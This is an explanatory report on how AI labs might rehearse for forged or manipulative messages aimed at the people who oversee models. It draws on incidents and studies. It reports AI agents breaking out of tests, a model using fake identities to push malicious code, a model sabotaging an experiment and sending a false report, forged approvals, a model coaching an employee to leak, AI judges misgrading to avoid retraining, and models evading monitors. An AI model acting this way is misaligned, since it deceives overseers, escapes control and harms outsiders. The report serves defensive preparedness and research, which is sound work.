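# Rehearsing an AI Lab's Response to Forged or Manipulative Messages from a Model or an Outside Attacker

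## Why forged messages are a special problem for an AI lab

AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A fairly small group of people has the authority to check, restrict or stop such a model, or to approve its next step. These overseers include company leaders, safety staff, on-call engineers and evaluators from outside organisations. They are seldom in the same room, so they communicate by chat, email, phone and video, and act on what they read and hear there.

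A forged message falsely claims to come from someone with authority, whether in text, voice or video. Manipulation is broader and means changing an overseer's decision through deception, pressure or selective information, with or without a false identity. Either could lead a lab to leave a dangerous model running or to switch off a harmless one that customers depend on. Hospitals and armies rehearse for emergencies, and many companies send their staff practice phishing emails, so a lab could plausibly rehearse for this too. No lab appears to have published an account of a drill for handling false orders about a model. The evidence on whether such a drill would help therefore comes mostly from other fields and from unplanned AI incidents.

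### What overseers decide by message

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes oversight inside a lab in unusual detail. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitoring software now pages responders at any hour for the most severe alerts, and the responders may end an experiment. A Safety Advisory Group of senior safety staff assesses models and safeguards and advises the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees all of this work. Outsiders also take part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises for two evaluation groups, METR and Redwood Research.

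The most urgent decision these people make is whether to stop a run. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, an alert led OpenAI's responders to a group of agents (models that act through software tools) that were using a package repository as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the repository with administrator rights, and OpenAI took it offline. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents reached the public internet. The agents had used a forged digital key to gain their administrator rights, but OpenAI describes no forged message to its staff in this episode. The decision to restart still went badly because some staff had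 facts that were missing from the messages others received.

Other decisions are communicated the same way. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says a provider may need to order staff to revoke access, freeze the pipelines that fine-tune a model, roll back to an earlier version known to be safe, or limit what an agent can do during an incident. Each of these orders can be reversed by another order, and OpenAI's new response plan is meant to establish who may approve restoration. Release approvals also cover internal use. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

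Closing an investigation may be the most useful item on the list to an attacker. Under OpenAI's new rule, paged teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. A convincing forged note from a colleague ("we looked at this yesterday, it's a known bug") would keep the activity running without anyone having to order it to continue.

We can test the evidence against an invented case. A lab is investigating one of its models and has cut off the model's access to internal systems. Late in the evening, the on-call engineer receives a message, apparently from the head of safety, ordering them to restore the model's access at once. The engineer is technically able to do it, and nobody else is awake.

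### What loss of control means

The danger in such a case is called loss of control, a term with no settled definition. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the US research institute RAND, uses a broader definition that covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, compared many such definitions and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" does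 some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

An engineer who wrongly restores one model's access has not lost control in the Safety Report's sense, because the engineer can cut the access again. On the Apollo scale, the mistake is probably a deviation, unless the model uses that access to reach something the engineer cannot switch off. The RAND wording suits rehearsal best because it locates the failure in the oversight, which is the part a lab can practise. Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, the person on call has to rely on their own judgement, which a manipulative message is designed to influence.

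### Who might be behind the message

The model itself may forge messages. In July 2026, a model being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, invented several online identities and used them to press a human reviewer to accept malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Smaller deceptions occur in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real programming sessions, found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them, including some in which agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

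A model can also manipulate an overseer under its own name. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models in simulated workplaces. In one run, set in an AI company, a model secretly disabled an experiment it had objected to, then sent the project lead a summary of a normal, successful run. The lead knew which system had written the summary, so checking the sender would not have exposed the deception.

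Outsiders can also pose as a leader or an evaluator. For example, a stranger could write to a lab claiming to be a METR researcher and ask for a batch of transcripts from an open investigation. This would look like ordinary work, since Wijk and colleagues legitimately received more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI, during what they call an unusually busy period for its staff.

The same stranger could hand the job to an AI system. If the lab's engineer refused the first request, a second "colleague" could write a minute later to vouch for it. Javed, a practitioner quoted in the trade publication CFOtech UK, says that such systems keep adapting after a rejection, do in minutes the background research that used to take days, and can "manufacture" their own corroboration. This is one person's judgement, not a measurement, but if Javed is right, training people to look for spelling mistakes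 and clumsy phrasing will lose much of its value.

The engineer in the running example cannot tell from the message's text whether a model, a person, or a person using a model wrote it. The usual defence is out-of-band verification, which means confirming a message through a separate channel that its sender did not supply, such as a phone number from the staff directory. This works against forgery but does much less against manipulation, because the real head of safety may have sent the order after reading a misleading summary from the model under investigation, and would confirm it in good faith.

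It is also getting harder to tell a person's message from a model's. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology start-up where AI agents worked through staff members' accounts, so an approval under a person's name might not have come from that person. A message can also do harm when nobody intends to deceive. At Meta, an AI agent posted advice on an internal forum without the approval of the employee who had prompted it, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive data they had no permission to view, according to Futurism's *Panic Stations*.

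### Why the usual emergency plans fall short

An attacker who sends forged messages relies on the defenders' own channel and needs it to keep working. An ordinary outage involves no such messages. In an ordinary break-in, the intruder usually wants data or money, and the defenders can talk among themselves while they work. An attacker could plausibly gain access to a lab's internal channel. During the July intrusion, agents obtained and tested working tokens, the digital keys that software uses to log in, for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform, though OpenAI's timeline for those days lists no message sent to staff with them. Some models don't need a stolen token because staff have already given them access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes an internal OpenAI model instructed to post its results only to Slack, the workplace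 chat service.

A model that works inside the company may also read the plan for containing it. The model in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues learned from staff chat that the team had overruled its objection, restricted its posting rights and scheduled the run. On 19 July, in OpenAI's real systems, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. A code word, a list of emergency contacts or a drill script is of little use if the model can read it.

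Some suspicious orders are real, so a lab cannot simply refuse them all. On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two new models, citing a national security threat without details, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026), which relied on an Axios report. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models and also gave no specifics of the concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

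Anti-phishing courses teach people to distrust messages that arrive unexpectedly, claim high authority, set a short deadline and give no explanation. This order did all four and was genuine. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had some context for the order, because the administration had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But a well-informed forger would have mentioned that threat to make a fake order believable.

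Obeying a false order to stop interrupts service and loses money, and the June shutdown shows that the losses can be large. Obeying a false order to restore is more dangerous because it may undo the containment altogether. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started, and that a contained system might resist removal "through deception or persuasion". The message in the running example is an order to restore.

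### Forms of rehearsal

US emergency planners divide exercises into seven types, some discussion-based and the others operations-based, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. Operations-based exercises involve "actual reaction" to a scenario, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, which means people make the calls and move the equipment. Security teams add tests in which someone plays the attacker. Five forms of exercise matter for a lab, and they differ most in what an observer can see.

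| Form | What happens to the engineer's message | What an observer can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise: a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scenario unfolds | The engineer reads it aloud and describes a response | Gaps in the plan, and disagreement about who may approve what | Whether the engineer would really do it |
| Drill: a rehearsal in which people carry out their response | The engineer makes the calls and checks, knowing that this is practice | Whether the phone numbers work and how long verification takes | Whether the engineer would have become suspicious unprompted |
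| Wargame: a simulation in which players' decisions, usually against an opponent, change what happens next | An opposing player wrote it, and answers a refusal with a new move | How a plan holds up against someone who adapts | Whether the game's rules resemble the world |
| Red-team test: people authorised to act as the attacker test the organisation | The red team sends it through the lab's real systems | Which routes get past the actual defences | The routes that the red team did not try |
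| Unannounced test: participants do not know that it is happening | It arrives on an ordinary shift | What the engineer does by habit | Often the reasons, unless someone asks afterwards |

The last two forms overlap because "red team" describes who attacks, while "unannounced" describes who knows about the test. A red-team test may therefore be secret or declared in advance. A simulated phishing email is a small unannounced test. Realistic tests are also risky, because an engineer who believes the message may restore a real model's access.

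### What would count as success

Studies of exercises often measure whether people feel prepared, then describe the result as if it showed that the organisation will suffer less harm. But people who feel prepared may not act differently, and acting differently may not reduce harm. An engineer can leave a tabletop exercise confident of spotting a false order and still obey the next one at the end of a long shift. Even if the engineer does call the head of safety before restoring anything, the lab may be no safer because the model has found another way in.

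Each outcome needs its own evidence. A questionnaire is enough to measure feelings. To measure behaviour, the lab has to observe staff, preferably some months after the training and alongside an untrained group. It should count both the genuine orders that people wrongly refused and the forged ones they obeyed, because staff who learned to distrust everything would obey few forged orders but might have failed to comply in June. Reduced harm is the hardest to show, since serious attacks are rare and a lab can't observe the incidents it avoided.

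OpenAI's own account shows how easily detection can be confused with response. The company says that its present monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That claim is about detection, but on 27 June people did receive an alert, investigated it, and let the run continue.

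## What AI models have done to the people who check them

In a July 2026 AISI test, a model used invented identities to pressure a human reviewer, though nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. AISI sets AI agents hacking exercises on simulated networks to measure what the models can do. The test compared a new exercise with an older one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI said it had never before seen deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

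### The July incident

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed to be told. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and keeps within its limits. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution, so the agent could not finish the task within the rules. AISI does not think this explains everything, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

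In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried methods that the rules allowed. When those failed, it turned to public software whose developers had no connection with the test, expecting a machine in the exercise to download it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's analysis, the model submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, while posing as a human user. An outside developer opened other code from the model in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model then invented a second person and used that identity to vouch for the change by email and in the public discussion.

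AISI reported that when someone publicly challenged an AI model's code change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. A maintainer rejected the code, but the model was still pressing for it to be accepted when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The evaluation team started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious submission and declared an incident. Within about an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the runs.

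Separate agents also helped each other. One left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that published its own login details so that others could use them. A lab therefore can't assume that two agents whose messages support the same story are independent sources.

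The maintainer could refuse more easily than the engineer in the running example. The requests came from strangers with no authority over the project, and another stranger had supplied a warning, whereas the engineer has a message from an apparent superior and nobody to ask. The maintainer's refusal is therefore weak evidence that lab staff would refuse too, and AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The model's use of a second identity is more relevant to the engineer's situation. Javed's warning that AI systems can manufacture their own corroboration had been one practitioner's opinion, and here a model did it to real people.

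Outside experts disagreed about how much the incident revealed. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that this incident and others at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had different causes but shared one failure, that "they weren't being monitored". In the same article Hobbhahn called the AISI experiment "good science and reasonable practice". Because the agents had no filters, the incident reveals less about models in ordinary use, where the filters are on. This limitation matters less for a lab's internal work, because labs also test models with their safeguards off.

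### Replaying the attack

AISI and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October 2026. Each replayed the incident without real internet access, so the model could not reach anyone. On a long task, a model runs out of room for everything it has read, so it summarises its work and continues from the summary. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The researchers then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer.

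After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays. Järviniemi and colleagues stress those three failures, but the prohibition worked in the other 22. Facts about who would be hurt had made no measurable difference to the model's behaviour at this stage.

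All of the seven models in the main comparison except Claude Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models. Even so, a model may give an overseer all the right answers about its intentions and then do the opposite.

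Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When the researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that a kind of "momentum" builds up. This would also explain why AISI's clarifications had so little effect, since AISI inserted them when the model was about to submit the code. If Anthropic is right, staff who interrupt a run at the first odd sign have a better chance of changing its course than staff who wait for proof. But the evidence comes from edits to the model's own notes and reasoning, and a message from a person might work differently.

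Both organisations also looked at how the model justified its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One circular reason was that a proper exercise would never involve attacking an uninvolved person, so this person must be part of the exercise. Every invalid reason they found favoured continuing, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. They call this "motivated reasoning", though they say they don't have enough information about training to explain it.

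A model's reasoning can mislead the systems that monitor it. In September, Anthropic assessed four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran new monitors over the record of the incident. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the same kinds of behaviour. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, so a monitor can be misled even when a model isn't hiding anything.

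People can be misled in the same way. In July Anthropic said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. A lab investigating a suspect model in a hurry could easily accept the model's own explanation, as Anthropic's staff did.

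### Why newer models attacked less

To see whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them between 200 and 500 times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the others had not tried.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
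|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column affects how to interpret some of the percentages. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might try if the attack were easier. At least one model, Opus 4.8, deceived people more often than it delivered code. It created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs, although it often ran out of room before it could go further.

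Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5 here. Anthropic's own replays showed the same pattern, with newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. AISI is more cautious than that and says its data cannot separate the two explanations. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it far more often.

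Anthropic's September assessment provides direct evidence that training can help. Biased reasoning had generally declined across the company's released models, and when researchers added more alignment exercises to a model's training, it declined further on a test that the training had not covered. The assessment doesn't show how much of the improvement in AISI's exercises came from training, and a lab planning a drill would be unwise to assume that its next model won't act against its overseers.

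### Incidents that took months to surface

AISI discovered its incident on the fourth day, but some others took longer to detect. In one Anthropic test, a Claude model used the Philadelphia police's online form to send an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model had not posed as anyone in authority, but it had sent false information to people whose job is to act on what they receive.

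One of the four break-ins in Anthropic's September assessment took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. In July, the company had searched roughly 141,000 records of test runs but missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff later came across while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

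A lab can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, whatever its reporting duties. These delays also suggest a weakness in emergency exercises, which usually begin with somebody raising the alarm. AISI's staff needed about an hour once they had an alert, so a drill that starts with the alert would rehearse the part that already worked.

### Simulated workplaces

Real incidents are few, and most involve outsiders, so researchers use fictional companies to test what a model might do to the people it works with. In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers blackmailed a user in some scenarios to avoid being shut down. The company has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios, though Lynch and colleagues found other failures when they looked for them in summer 2026.

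In their study, an auditing model runs the simulation, and in the case described below it also plays the human staff. The tested model reads files, sends messages and uses tools as it would in a real deployment. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times per model. A separate model, GPT-5.5, read each record and sorted it into a category such as "covert sabotage" or "compliant". The researchers read the most striking records themselves.

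Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model in the opening section that secretly disabled an experiment and reported a normal run. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. The other eleven models hid only one intervention between them, an unauthorised backup by Kimi K2.6. Open interference was much more common. Every model overrode the team in at least two of its 20 runs, and usually told the team.

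The project lead eventually exposed the sabotage by asking specifically whether the run had used the approved files and whether the summary had left out any local changes. The model admitted that it had replaced the files, and wrote that the questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". Staff can practise asking questions like these, which work even when the message really comes from its apparent sender.

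In a second version, the model made up the results the team expected, and the lead caught it by comparing the model files themselves. The model then confessed, but its reasoning shows that it hoped the confession would start a large investigation and so halt the experiment. The overseers would have received a true statement from a known sender, and the natural response, stopping everything, was what the model had been trying to bring about. A drill that only trains people to detect lies would not prepare them for this.

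### Coaching an employee to leak

The subtlest case of manipulation in the study involves almost no lying. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic. The company was about to announce that a new model could resist a known attack even when the attacker supplied 150 examples. Atlas found older results in which the same model had failed against 15 examples. It told the head of evaluations, then the team lead, then the company's leadership, who replied that they had seen the files and were confident in the result. Atlas accepted that the decision was theirs.

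After the launch, the head of evaluations suddenly resigned and the older results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email an outside audit team, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who was frightened but possibly willing to act. Atlas gave her a link to the evidence, said the link might soon disappear, and told her that other labs were praising the misleading result. It also warned her about the risk to her job and said, "I'm not asking you to be a whistleblower." Atlas then drafted an innocent-sounding technical question, which Jenny posted in a channel that researchers at other labs could read.

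Several facts make this more complicated than a bad model corrupting a good employee. Atlas's concern was legitimate, Jenny contacted Atlas several times on her own initiative, and its private reasoning shows what Lynch and colleagues describe as real moral conflict. They object that Atlas worked around a decision by the company's leadership and used a person to do what the system had stopped it from doing. The researchers had told the auditing model never to suggest leaking, so the idea came from Atlas.

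Nobody knows how often models would do this. Lynch and colleagues had no reliable automatic way to score the coaching, because each message looks reasonable by itself and the pressure is only visible across the whole sequence. They could count how often a model sent confidential information outside the company directly, which was rare. Opus 4.7 did it in three of 20 runs, and each of the other twelve models did it at most once. A human overseer would have the same difficulty as the automatic judge. A drill with only one suspicious email won't test whether staff notice pressure that builds up over days.

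### When the checker is also a model

Overseers also depend on reports from models that grade other models. Lynch and colleagues showed AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was no. When the researchers told the judges that developers would use a "no" to discourage such refusals in future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they said instead that a "yes" would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7%.

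Four models from other developers gave wrong answers between about 1% and 14% of the time. The comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. A stricter definition of "following instructions" reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, though in most of the remaining cases it gave no usable answer, often because it deliberately refused. This is an improvement, because the people in charge can see a refusal but not a wrong grade.

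In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as the judge and ran the whole audit before writing its report. It gave the wrong grade in all ten runs in which a truthful grade would have led to retraining. In one of those runs, the report described the refusal accurately but gave the opposite grade, so anyone who saw only the grade, on a dashboard for example, would have been misinformed.

### Invented approvals

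The message in the running example claims a superior's authority, and some models have done something close to this in simulations. In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a security team whose manager was boarding a flight. It installed unauthorised security procedures and listed the manager as the approver. It then tried to create a record of permission after the fact, and deleted files once it learned that it could lose its access for making unauthorised changes.

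Another scenario put models on the laptop of a start-up founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. Grok 4.3 changed the board minutes to show that the board had approved the payment. GPT-5.4 drafted a board consent to approve it retrospectively. GPT-5.5 complied with several of the founder's earlier requests but refused to rewrite the minutes. While the founder was away, Gemini 3 Flash used his chat account to ask the company's lawyer not to contact outside counsel until the founder's plane had landed. Because the message came from the founder's real account, checking the account would not have shown the lawyer that a model wrote it.

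In the closest real example, which is more modest, the coding agents from the opening section claimed a review agent's approval that they did not have. No model impersonates a leader of its own lab to that lab's staff in AISI's account of the July incident, the study by Lynch and colleagues, or OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion. The order to the engineer therefore combines things that models have done separately. Mythos 5 used false identities against real people, and in simulations, Gemini models forged an approval and wrote from a boss's account. A lab rehearsing this scenario would be preparing for a plausible next step without evidence that it has already happened.

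### Staged scenarios and models that recognise a test

One objection to the workplace studies is that researchers wrote the scenarios to make models fail, which Lynch and colleagues acknowledge. They searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low failure rate for another model may only mean that they never found the version that would have made it fail. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but too few to rank the models. They argue that a concrete failure gives developers something to measure and guard against before they hand agents more authority. This is a good answer for someone designing a drill, because a drill scenario has to be possible but doesn't have to be common, though the studies are a poor guide to how much money and staff time the threat deserves.

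The other objection, that models may recognise a test, is harder to answer because recognition could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more freely, since nobody would get hurt, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. But if it suspects that someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, which would hide the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues saw signs of both. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replayed incident because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

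Lynch and colleagues chose main examples in which the model never mentioned a test, but they concede that a model could recognise one without writing it down. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that sabotaged the experiment most often, wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its sabotage in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. An experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives stronger evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, its rate of blackmail in the 2025 scenario rose from zero to about 7%, so for that model, at least, the perfect score was partly a result of recognising the test.

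AISI bases its reply to the first kind of distortion on the July incident, in which Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated when they were real. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is thus poor evidence that it is. OpenAI has found signs of the same belief in 0.76% of its own internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think nothing is at stake.

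Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In separate tests, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, and called this its most encouraging finding. But it could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

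## How outsiders have impersonated people in authority

People have been sending organisations' staff false orders in a leader's name for years, though no model is known to have done this to a lab. Since 2024, strangers have posed as chief executives, a finance chief, a US Secretary of State and a senior employee of Anthropic. Most of them wanted money or passwords, and no known case involved an order to restore or release an AI model. A lab can still learn from these cases how people respond when someone in authority appears to ask for something unusual.

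| Case | What the target saw or heard | What the impostor wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | A message, then a video call with a fake finance chief and fake colleagues | 15 confidential payments | The employee paid about $25 million, then checked with head office |
| Ferrari, 2024 | Calls in the chief executive's voice from an unfamiliar number | Help with a confidential currency deal | The target asked a personal question and the caller hung up |
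| Marco Rubio, 2025 | Texts and voicemails on the messaging app Signal | Access to information or accounts | No official is publicly known to have complied |
| Fake executives and lawyers, 2024–26 (alleged) | A chief executive's voice or image, then lawyers who confirmed the story | Large bank transfers | Companies lost more than $129 million |
| AI policy experts, 2026 | Emails in the names of real experts | Passwords, after an invitation to work together | At least one target asked others in the field and found the impostor |
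| Binance, 2026 | A sham job interview | A way into the company | Hackers stole about $6.3 billion |

### The video call at Arup

The fraud at Arup, a London-based engineering firm, began with a message to an employee in Hong Kong about a "confidential transaction". The message seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, according to the design magazine Dezeen. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call in which the fraudsters used deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to pose as the chief financial officer and several other colleagues. He put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers totaling 200 million Hong Kong dollars, about $25.6 million, Fortune (2024) reported. Arup declined to confirm the sum, according to ENR's *Engineer Arup Is Identified as Deepfake Phishing Scheme Victim*.

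The employee's first instinct was right, but he abandoned it after the call. The people who sent the message had also arranged the call, so it confirmed nothing, though it must have felt like a second check because it used a different medium and several familiar people seemed to be present. He discovered the fraud when he eventually contacted head office, but by then the money had gone to five bank accounts. Contacting head office before the first transfer would have saved all of it.

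Arup told Construction Briefing that "none of our internal systems were compromised" (*Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*). If so, a security team watching for intruders would have had nothing to notice. A lab could fail in the same way with its technical defences intact, because the engineer in the running example can already restore the model's access.

### The question at Ferrari

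A Ferrari executive took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, according to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*. The caller said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential. He said a deal might run into trouble over China and he needed a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive noticed a slightly mechanical tone, apologised, and said he had to identify the caller. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the call ended at once.

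The imitation was convincing enough to reproduce Vigna's southern Italian accent, and the executive became suspicious only during a follow-up call, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. His question about the book Vigna had recommended worked because the answer was private. Such a question would be less useful against a model that can read staff chat, where Vigna might have made the recommendation. Calling Vigna back on his usual number would not have depended on a secret.

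The attempt at Ferrari failed, and so did an elaborate attempt the same year to impersonate Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising company WPP (Fortune, 2024).

### Accomplices who confirm the story

In November 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with a version of this fraud. According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the indictment alleges that between July 2024 and February 2026 they used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image on calls with an employee. The supposed executive asked for help with a confidential transaction and told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm. The defendants allegedly posed as those lawyers too, to back up the request. Companies lost more than $129 million, including a UK financial technology firm that lost about $11.6 million.

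No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, an employee could have phoned a second person, asked sensible questions, received consistent answers and still been talking to the fraudsters. Mythos 5 did something similar in the AISI incident when it invented a second person to vouch for its code. Out-of-band verification would rule out accomplices whose contact details came from the caller.

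The scheme also shows how hard it is to estimate the risk. The group targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, but the reports do not give the share that paid. The better-known cases have a similar problem, because a fraud usually becomes public after a huge loss or a clever escape, not when an employee simply ignores the message.

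Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* tells readers to treat pressure to act quickly and quietly as a warning sign. Secrecy was also part of the Arup and Ferrari cases. It helps a fraudster because it discourages the target from asking a colleague.

The advice is harder to follow in a lab, because staff investigating a model may have good reason to keep their plans out of any channel the model can read. A forged message that says "Don't discuss this on Slack, it can see us" could therefore sound responsible. An engineer who receives it can stay off Slack and still phone the head of safety. A message that also forbids the phone call deserves much more suspicion.

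### Impostors in politics and AI policy

An outsider can impersonate a leader without gaining access to the leader's organisation. In mid-June 2025, an unknown person opened a Signal account in the name of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The impostor left voicemails for at least two of them, according to a State Department cable obtained by CBS News (*"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*). The security association ASIS International notes that the account's display name looked like an email address but did not work as one. A recipient would have discovered this by trying to email it.

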